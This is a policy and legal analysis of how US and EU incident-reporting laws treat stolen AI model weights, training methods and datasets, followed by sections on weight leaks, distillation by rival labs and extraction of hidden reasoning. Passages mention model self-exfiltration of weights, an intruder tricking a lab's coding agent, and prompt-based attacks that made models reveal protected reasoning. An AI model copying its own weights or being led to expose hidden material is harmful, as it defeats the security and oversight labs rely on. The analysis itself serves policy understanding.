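The reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, but the act's penalties apply only to large ones. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That fine is very little for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, so a large lab would probably care less about it than about its reputation and its relationship with the state.

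New York defines a critical safety incident the same way California does. The final version of its law, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), differs mainly in its timing. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident after it determines that one occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one did. A lab therefore can't postpone the deadline by keeping an investigation open, as it might try under California's rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

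New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that SB 53 has no such limit and may therefore reach developers outside California. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research.

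### The European definition of a serious incident

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Models with systemic risk are roughly the most capable models on the EU market.

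The Act's own definition of a serious incident doesn't include theft. As quoted by DLA Piper (2025), it covers an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition is about harm that an AI system causes, and copying a system's files doesn't make it malfunction, though a lab could argue that stolen weights are serious harm to its property.

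The Act's explanatory text supports the same reading. Under *Recital 115*, the reporting duty applies when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The recital mentions model theft and accidental leakage only later, under a separate duty to keep models secure, where it recommends securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. The legislators were clearly aware that all of these could be stolen, but they discussed preventing theft and didn't mention reporting it.

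The European Commission nevertheless interprets the duty more broadly. In the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the AI Office takes it to cover "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including exfiltration of the model's parameters, because such a breach may affect the provider's other duties to reduce the model's risks and keep it secure. This is a reasonable policy, though it stretches the Act's definition. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

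### How the Code of Practice treats stolen weights

The five-day deadline comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. Measure 9.3 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, requires companies to report within five days if "the involvement of their model (directly or indirectly) led to" a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks".

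This wording fits a model that hacks into a company or copies itself to another server. It fits poorly when an intruder copies a model file, because the file was involved in the theft but didn't lead to it. The final report raises a similar problem, since it must include an analysis of the model outputs that led to the incident, and a model sitting in storage didn't produce any.

The Code's glossary supports a broader reading. It defines "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as access to or transfer of weights or "associated assets" from secure storage, "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". If only the model's own actions counted, the mention of an unauthorised actor would matter only in unusual cases, such as an intruder who tricked the lab's coding agent into opening the storage system. Under the Code, signatories should also interpret it in line with its purpose and guidance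 from the AI Office, and the guidelines clearly include exfiltration.

The broader reading is therefore probably right, and a signatory that didn't report stolen weights would be taking a serious risk. But the Code provides that the AI Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. A lab determined to fight a fine could argue that a theft isn't a serious incident until it leads to one of the harms in the Act.

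Under the glossary, unauthorised access is also enough, so the lab might have to report an intruder who opened the weights but didn't copy them. The phrase "associated assets" is undefined, but it most naturally covers files that go with a particular model, such as its configuration and the code needed to run it. It probably doesn't cover every training method the lab used.

The Code defines a near miss as an event that could have become a serious incident but didn't. Signatories don't have to report near misses separately, but their reports on actual incidents must eventually include any connected patterns found in their monitoring, which can include data on near misses. If a lab left its weights on an open server for a week and its logs showed that no outsider had opened them, the exposure would probably count as a near miss. If the logs were missing, the lab would have to decide whether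 it suspected a breach "with reasonable likelihood", because such a suspicion is enough to require a report.

The initial report, due within five days, covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the response, and the lab can mark information as missing. The lab must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. For other incidents, the initial report is due within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

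Under the Code, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts this will hold in practice. A lab that reports stolen weights tells the regulator that its security failed, and security is a separate duty under the same article of the Act.

### Signatories and fines

By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral had signed the Code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident rules, and Meta had refused to sign.

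The AI Act still applies to a company that hasn't signed the Code. The company must report serious incidents without undue delay, but it doesn't have to meet the Code's five-day limit. The European Commission expects such companies to show in some other way that they comply with the Act, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. The Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and may take their commitments into account when setting a fine.

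The reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. For models that were on the EU market before August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the weights of one of these older models leaked today, the lab would therefore have a good argument for not reporting it.

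### Public companies and Form 8-K

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in July 2023, requires a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the business, but it can leave out technical details that would hinder its response if disclosed. The US attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety.

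This is the only one of the four rules that clearly treats all of a lab's secrets alike. It covers unauthorised events on a company's information systems that endanger the confidentiality of the information there, so it can apply to training methods and datasets as well as weights. It would not apply if a researcher explained a method to a rival in person, because no information system was involved. It is also the only one of the four that makes individual incidents public.

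The rule applies to companies that file regular reports with the SEC. Alphabet must follow it for Google DeepMind, and Microsoft and Meta must follow it for their own AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic were private when the SEC adopted the rule. A private lab becomes subject to it only when it has to start filing these reports, usually because it has listed its shares. Until then, the public has no right to hear about a theft, though the lab's investors may have one by contract.

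Materiality also depends on the size of the company. A loss that would be disastrous for a start-up could easily be immaterial to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's annual revenue is in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a stolen method worth $100 million, the figure Dario Amodei gave for some of the labs' secrets, would be less than a thousandth of that. Investors might still care if the theft let a competitor catch up, or if the company lost its best model.

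### Three thefts

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of an unreleased model, which the lab trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to sell in Europe. The security team discovers this on a Monday. As far as anyone knows, nobody has been hurt.

The lab doesn't have to report the theft in California, and wouldn't have to in New York after 1 January, because the theft has not caused an injury. The model is large enough to meet both states' definitions, and neither requires it to be on sale. If the lab has signed the EU Code, it should report by Saturday. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin when the main training run starts, so the Code can cover a model that isn't yet on sale.

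The EU's position is less clear for a model the lab never intends to sell. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But according to the European Commission, a lab can place a model on the market by using it for internal processes essential to a product it provides to others. An internal model that writes the code for a lab's chatbot might therefore count as placed on the market, while a purely experimental one probably wouldn't, even if its weights were just as dangerous.

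If the lab belonged to a public company, managers would also have to consider whether the theft was material. If they decided on Wednesday that it was, they would have until the following Tuesday to tell the public. The lab might then be announcing the theft while still trying to hide from the thief how much it knew.

Now suppose the intruder takes the lab's training recipe instead. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't list training methods among the things a thief might take. The weights clause wouldn't apply even if a rival used the recipe to train a model that later killed someone, and the catastrophe clause concerns risks from the developer's own frontier model. In the EU, the lab could argue over whether the recipe is an "associated asset", but the break-in itself would be a stronger reason to report. The guidelines cover serious breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure, with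 exfiltration of weights as only one example, so a break-in at the servers where the lab trains a current model would probably qualify.

An employee who copied the recipe to a personal account, as Linwei Ding did with Google's chip documents, would be a harder case. Because the employee had permission to open the files, the lab could plausibly treat the copying as a breach of contract and trust rather than a cybersecurity breach. The Code lists industrial espionage among the insider threats that signatories should guard against, but it does so in its rules on security, and that doesn't make every case of insider copying a serious incident. A lab that didn't report would have a reasonable defence, though it might prefer not to rely on it.

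A stolen dataset would also fall outside the two state laws. In the EU, an intrusion to steal a dataset would raise much the same questions as one to steal the recipe, though the link to a particular model may be weaker because a lab can train several models on one dataset. If the data includes personal information, data protection laws may require the lab to notify a regulator and the people affected, regardless of the data's value to competitors.

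### The compute threshold

The first example assumed a model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Many of the best models may be below it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company used fewer operations than this to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

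If one of those models were stolen, the state reporting rules wouldn't apply, even if the thief used it to kill someone. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained any model above the threshold, but the duty to report covers only incidents that concern its frontier models. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

SB 53 counts the computing power used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes as well as the original training run, so a figure for Anthropic's base model alone would be misleading. If a lab used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a base model and another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified on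 Twitter that the company's figure includes this later training. The figure therefore seems roughly comparable to the total SB 53 counts.

The EU's count includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which often comes from a larger model. SB 53 doesn't mention that computation, so it's unclear whether California's count includes it. If a lab used a lot of computation to generate data with one model and then trained a smaller one on the results, its EU total could be much higher than its Californian total. It isn't clear which way of counting Anthropic used.

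Kaplan said only "most" models, and a reply to backslashN's post points out that Anthropic's largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold. If they are, SB 53 would still cover some of the weights that would be most harmful to lose. But if labs keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, the threshold will cover fewer and fewer of the models it was meant to cover.

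McCandlish has acknowledged that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs by itself can miss capable models, and that it left the Hugging Face intrusion outside the rules, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden other companies.

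The EU already presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, but the Commission can also designate a smaller model, and a provider can argue that a larger one doesn't pose such risk. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter said they had assumed its rules would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ within a few years, many of them nowhere near the frontier.

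That is a good argument against requiring an expensive risk assessment for every such model. It is a weaker argument against a duty to report theft, because a developer would have very little to do under that duty unless somebody stole its weights. California could keep the 10²⁶ threshold for the rest of SB 53 and use a lower one for reporting incidents.

Outsiders also can't easily check whether a model is above the threshold, because most labs keep their training computation secret for competitive reasons. A lab's decision not to report may therefore depend on a number that only the lab knows. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

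### Has federal law replaced the state rules?

President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws in December 2025, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, an analysis from around March 2026, concludes that displacing California's or New York's rules would take further agency action or a court case. It advises companies to assume for the near term that both remain fully in effect. Congress could also replace both laws with a federal statute.

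Federal rules could replace the reporting duties in both acts. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, and California can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if that rule is at least roughly as strict. New York has a similar option but requires developers to send the state a copy of any federal report. A weaker federal rule would replace the state duties only if it legally pre-empted them.

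### Should more leaks be reportable?

The best argument for a narrow trigger is that these laws are about safety. A state emergency office has no obvious reason to hear that one company has copied another's training recipe, and the company that lost it can sue. If labs had to report every suspicious download, officials would get many notices about commercial disputes and might miss the one about a model that could help build a weapon. SB 53's legislative findings also mention the need to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

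An office that collects detailed accounts of how thieves got into AI labs would itself be an attractive target for thieves. California's legislature was concerned that publishing incident reports could endanger the public or hamper the response, so it exempted them from public records requests. New York exempted them too. California will publish anonymised, aggregated figures every year from 2027 and New York from 2028, although there are so few labs that even an anonymous total might be revealing.

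But the confidentiality rules also weaken the case for a narrow trigger, because a lab that reports a theft privately doesn't have to reveal its secrets to the public or its competitors. The report is also short. California's form requires little more than the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. After the theft of a frontier model, a lab will have to do far more paperwork for its lawyers and insurers.

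The main argument for a wider trigger is that a warning is most useful in the weeks after a theft, when intelligence agencies can look for the thief and other labs can check for the same intruder. A report required only after somebody dies comes too late for most of this. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes incident reporting as a way to alert governments, and SB 53's own findings likewise emphasise "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

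The labs' own frameworks treat the theft of a dangerous model as a safety problem even before the thief uses it, and a lab can't take stolen weights back. If that's right, labs should have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights confidentially, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The case for mandatory reporting is much weaker for training methods and datasets. Their loss usually adds less immediate danger, and it would be hard to write a rule that covered important methods but not ordinary conversations between researchers.

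New York may be able to require more reporting without passing another law. The RAISE Act allows the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to consider additional reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". A rule requiring confidential reports of stolen weights seems to fit that description, although a lab could argue that the office can't remove a condition that the legislature deliberately included.

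## Model weights: copied files, unauthorised use and imitation from outputs

The AI incident-reporting laws deal with model weights more directly than with any other trade secret. Weights are also the easiest secret to define, because they exist as a file. A thief who copies the whole file can use the model immediately.

A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights file), stored at one byte each, takes up a trillion bytes, or one terabyte. That is about 330 million pages of typed text, at 3,000 bytes a page. The training idea that made the model good may fit on one page, so an employee could remember it after leaving but could not memorise the file.

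The size of model weights also gives a lab time to react. Copying a terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about 93 days if the lab caps outgoing traffic at one megabit per second. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic when it activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Similar limits would not protect a training method, which takes far less data to record.

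The five security levels in the labs' safety frameworks come from RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*. The study focuses on weights because a finished model combines the results of everything a lab has spent on data, algorithms and computation. It lists 38 ways to steal the weights, including stealing passwords, bribing staff and tampering with hardware. It also sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and each security level is meant to stop the corresponding class. The study mainly recommends keeping every copy of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. RAND judged that no lab could yet reach the fifth level without help from national security agencies.

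### Partial, altered and encrypted copies

A thief may take only part of the weights file, or a changed version of it. The most useful test is whether the thief can now run the model or something close to it and, if not, how much it would cost to make that possible.

Suppose a trillion-parameter model has 100 layers of equal size and a thief copies three of them, about 30 gigabytes. The thief can't run the model, because it passes every input through all the layers. But the shapes of the arrays reveal part of the design, so an algorithmic secret has leaked even though the model hasn't. A thief who copies 99 layers may have a usable model, because language models often work tolerably with one middle layer missing. Some retraining can repair much of the damage for a tiny fraction of the original cost.

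Outsiders have extracted part of a model's weights without anything that looked like a file transfer. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 on queries to OpenAI's public service and recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, up to a mathematical transformation. That layer alone was not enough to run the models. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to prevent this kind of extraction.

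A compressed copy is much more serious, because it usually performs only slightly worse than the original. The usual method, quantisation, stores each number with fewer bits, so going from eight bits to four shrinks the terabyte to 500 gigabytes. Even if few of its stored numbers match the originals exactly, the thief has the model in practice. A thief who retrains a stolen model has still stolen it, although the changes may make its origin harder to prove.

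Adapters are harder to classify. Many developers customise a model by leaving its weights unchanged and training a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter. For a model array of 10,000 by 10,000, or 100 million numbers, a typical adapter might be two arrays of 10,000 by 16, or 320,000 numbers in total. The computer multiplies these two together to produce a full-sized correction, which it adds to the original array. An adapter is useless without the model it modifies, so someone who steals only the adapter gets very little if that model is secret, but effectively gets the finished product if the model is free to download.

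Finally, a thief might copy an encrypted file without its key. Security staff would call this exfiltration, and a US prosecutor could probably charge it as attempted theft of a trade secret, but the secret hasn't leaked because the thief can't read the file. The lab is still in a weaker position, because the thief now needs only the key, which is typically 32 bytes long and too small for caps on outgoing traffic to stop. The lab also can't re-encrypt the stolen copy.

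### Using a model without copying it

A person can also benefit from a restricted model without holding its weights, for example by logging in with someone else's credentials. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. Customers used the models to make non-consensual deepfake images. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the case as an example of how far such services spread, since the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. In 2026 unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos model through a vendor.

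Unauthorised use of a model through access credentials isn't theft of its weights. The owner can end it by cancelling the credentials, and until then the model usually runs with its safeguards on and its queries logged. Someone who has a copy of the weights can remove the safeguards and keep the model forever.

The difference between copying the weights and using the model without authorisation matters less if the intruder only needs the model once. A criminal who wants help with a single cyberattack can get it in an afternoon and has no further use for the weights. The difference also matters less if the intruder gets into the lab's internal systems, where researchers may run versions of the model without the usual safeguards. The intruder could then do a lot of damage using the lab's own chips, without copying anything.

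### LLaMA and Miqu

The two best-known leaks of weights both began with people who had permission to hold the files.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023. It published a paper describing their architecture and training data, but gave the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the anonymous forum 4chan. At two bytes per parameter, the four models came to about 235 gigabytes, which an ordinary home connection could download in a day.

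Meta acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended its approach and kept giving researchers access. It also sent takedown notices, including one to the code-hosting site GitHub over a tool for downloading the weights. By then the copies had spread too far for the notices to have much effect. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking how the company had assessed the risks. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially.

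LLaMA is a fairly clean test of what weights are worth by themselves, because Meta had already published most of the rest. Within weeks, a programmer was running a compressed version on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford University trained the smallest model to follow instructions for less than $600, using 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model. The resulting system, Alpaca, was also an early case of distillation.

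In late January 2024, an anonymous account posted Miqu, a model with 70 billion parameters, on Hugging Face. Users thought its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He said that it was an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2, and that the leaked copy was compressed and watermarked. The largest posted file was about 50 gigabytes, while the model would take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. People ran the leaked copy without difficulty.

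Mistral doesn't seem to have demanded that Hugging Face remove the files. Mensch commented there that the uploader "might consider attribution". Mistral could probably have sued the employee, since early access normally comes with a duty of confidence, but it had better models on the way and little to gain from a lawsuit. A lab that lost its best unreleased model would presumably respond more forcefully.

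As of early December 2026, no leading lab has publicly confirmed that anyone has stolen the weights of one of its best models. That is only mildly reassuring, because a lab may not notice a careful theft, and the AI laws that might require it to report one would keep the report confidential.

### How distillation works

Rivals can reproduce much of what a model can do without breaking into anything. In the simplest form of distillation, a developer sends a question x to a strong model, records the answer y, and adjusts a new model to make y a more likely response to x. The training error is −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the new model gives that answer. The average error over many answers is lowest when the new model gives each answer with the same probability as the strong one. So the new model learns to imitate the strong one on the kinds of question the developer asked.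 It doesn't copy any of the strong model's weights and can have a completely different architecture.

According to CNAS, developers also use a strong model to write practice tasks, clean up training data, and grade another model's attempts at hard problems. Grading is especially useful for work such as translating a whole program into another programming language, where checking the result takes a capable model.

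Distillation is an ordinary technique. Labs use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and OpenAI has sold a tool for it. Disputes arise when a company distils somebody else's model without permission.

### The accusations against Chinese labs

On 23 February 2026, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the firms had allegedly bought it from resellers that each ran large numbers of accounts. The breakdown was very uneven:

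- MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges, aimed at coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.
- Moonshot had over 3.4 million, covering coding, data analysis, computer use and vision. It later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.
- DeepSeek had over 150,000, less than 1% of the total. Some of its prompts used Claude to grade answers, and others asked for politically safe replies to questions about subjects such as dissidents.

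Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attributions, which it based on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. It didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust, although OpenAI and Google made similar complaints the same month.

Anthropic's post includes no response from any of the three firms. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when its researchers told reviewers of their *Nature* paper that its R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-written text. Their answer concerned only R1 and OpenAI, and doesn't address Anthropic's figures.

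CNAS cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that the exchanges amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At about four bytes per token, that is 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes, similar in size to the weights of a trillion-parameter model. But a cap on outgoing traffic wouldn't stop this kind of imitation, because the text leaves in the same way as any other customer's answers.

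It is far less clear how much this helped. CNAS argues that, even divided among the three firms, the tokens collected would exceed by "orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion that DeepSeek reportedly used in one stage of training R1. An equal split would give each firm 50 to 133 billion tokens, or roughly 8 to 21 times as many. But the split wasn't equal, and the claim holds up much better for MiniMax than for DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, its share would have been about 1.4 to 3.7 billion tokens, which is less than the 6.4 billion used in that training stage.

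CNAS acknowledge that nobody can measure the benefit of distillation directly. That would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. They instead infer that distillation works because competitive companies wouldn't otherwise spend so much on it. This is reasonable evidence that distillation helps, but it gives little indication of how much.

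In July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, as Johnson reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). In September Anthropic published a second set of cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reported 151 million queries linked to the Chinese company Alibaba alone, more than nine times the February total for all three firms.

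The same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning about the Chinese campaigns. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the original three companies, and described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement. They also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

The warning carries weight because the agencies can see things that the labs can't, but some of its details are odd. The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and another model, V3, to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet their list of the models it used includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The dates as given can't all be right, although DeepSeek did release later versions of its models. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, but distilling that model is hard to describe as an attack because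 OpenAI released its weights under a permissive licence.

### Is distillation misappropriation?

American officials and companies often call unauthorised distillation theft. To make that claim under trade secret law, a lab would need an argument roughly like this:

1. What a model can do, taken as a whole, is valuable information that the lab keeps secret.
2. A rival that collects millions of outputs and trains on them acquires or uses that information.
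3. Collecting them through false accounts, in breach of the terms of service, is improper means.
4. So the rival has misappropriated a trade secret.

An obvious objection to the first premise is that the lab sells the outputs. Anyone who pays can see how the model answers. OpenAI's terms give customers ownership of the outputs they receive, but forbid them to use those outputs to develop competing models. It's difficult for a lab to claim an answer as a secret after selling it to a customer who is free to publish it.

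The lab could reply that the secret is the whole collection rather than any single answer. *Compulife Software v. Newman* gives this argument some support. Compulife let the public look up individual life-insurance quotes for free, and its competitors used a bot to collect tens of millions of them. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida and two neighbouring states, held that free access to each quote didn't mean that anyone could take the database. In 2024 it upheld a finding of misappropriation.

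That case is the most helpful precedent for the labs, but it isn't a perfect match. The scrapers copied a large part of a database that Compulife already had. A lab's secret is the model's weights, which produce answers rather than store a collection of them, and the distiller doesn't get the weights.

The second premise conflicts with the right to reverse engineer a rival's product. Distillers often copy a model's behaviour without finding out how it works, and a lab might object that this doesn't count as studying the product. But that objection weakens the lab's case, because a distiller that still doesn't know how the model works hasn't learned the secret.

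Terms of service are contracts, so someone who breaks them is normally liable only for breach of contract. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California held that reverse engineering software in breach of its licence was not "improper means" under the state's trade secret law. EU law is less favourable to those who train models on another model's outputs, because the recitals of the Trade Secrets Directive accept that a contract can rule out reverse engineering.

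Deception is a much better basis for the third premise than breach of contract. Deception counts as improper means, and the right to reverse engineer generally depends on the buyer having got the product honestly. A Chinese lab that Anthropic refuses to serve can hardly get Claude without somebody lying about who the customer is. An American start-up that distils Claude through an account in its own name is breaking its contract, but it hasn't deceived anyone about its identity.

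The argument is therefore fairly strong in showing improper means but weak in identifying the secret. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article by a lawyer who favours sanctions, calls it a "novel question" whether extracted outputs are trade secrets at all. It suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, may fit better. CNAS add wire fraud as a possible charge. The Ninth Circuit has held that breaking a website's terms isn't enough to violate the Act, but that returning after the owner has expressly withdrawn permission can be. A distiller who opens new accounts after Anthropic bans the old ones looks more like the second case. Any of these legal claims would have little effect on a defendant who stays in China.

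Critics also accuse the labs of hypocrisy, because the labs trained their own models on text scraped from the internet without asking. Just Security treats this as an obvious counterargument that supporters of sanctions have to answer. The accusation isn't a legal defence, since a company can infringe other people's rights and still have rights of its own. But it is awkward for the labs, because they have argued in copyright cases that a model doesn't take a text by learning from it, and a distiller can say much the same about learning from Claude.

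### Hidden reasoning

The first premise becomes more plausible when the lab doesn't sell the outputs in question. Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI gives developers who use its service only a summary of this reasoning, partly because the full version includes abandoned attempts and corrections, which make it better training material than the final answer. OpenAI calls the full version "protected reasoning" in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026.

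In that post OpenAI described a July campaign to extract such reasoning. It found 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days, and the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when it stopped the operation. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot. Johnson noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this and told him it was withholding further information for security reasons. The operators got the models to reveal reasoning that OpenAI meant to hide, without breaking into a database or defeating the company's encryption.

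In October, the security company Xint published another way to obtain the reasoning. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Xint found the flaw in August, and that OpenAI confirmed it, fixed it on 23 October and paid a $6,000 reward. OpenAI had already strengthened its protections in August, after other researchers reported a related weakness that also affected Anthropic and Google, but those changes didn't cover the feature Xint tested.

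Xint recovered real reasoning, so some secret material did reach outsiders, who reported the flaw and were paid. Xint argued that a rival could have used the flaw to distil OpenAI's models on a large scale. It didn't report training a model on what it extracted. There is no public evidence that anybody else exploited this flaw before the fix, so although the material was exposed, a leak to anyone besides Xint is unproven.

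Hidden reasoning fits the definition of a trade secret much better than ordinary answers do. OpenAI withholds it from customers and spends money to protect it. There is also evidence that the secrecy is valuable. OpenAI trained smaller models on cybersecurity and coding tasks and found that those given the exact reasoning did better than those given only summaries, according to O'Shei (2026), *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, a blog post about OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

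In court, a lab would still probably have to claim a large collection of reasoning, because each piece answers one customer's question and few would be worth much alone. A defendant could also question whether the lab's protections were reasonable. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The lower rate would help OpenAI, but the 54% rate might help a defendant who had distilled the earlier model, although the law doesn't require perfect security.

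O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it often gives the first sign that an automated system is going wrong. This is a serious drawback of secrecy, since a summary may leave out the warning that a company's AI agent is about to delete the wrong files. OpenAI would presumably reply that full reasoning also helps people build hacking models that have no safeguards. Both could be right, and a lab could try to meet both concerns by showing full reasoning only to customers it has checked carefully.

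### What Washington has done

In a memorandum of 23 April 2026 (NSTM-4), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy found that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. It promised to share information with US companies and look for ways to hold the distillers accountable. The office's head, Michael Kratsios, also warned that distillers could strip out a model's security protections, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

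A memorandum can't turn distillation into misappropriation, and the administration seems to doubt that existing law is enough. Its memorandum treats both the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Defend Trade Secrets Act as inadequate against large-scale extraction, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026).

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. In May, the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost $35 million up to 2031 if Congress provided the money. The bill hadn't become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case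 for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

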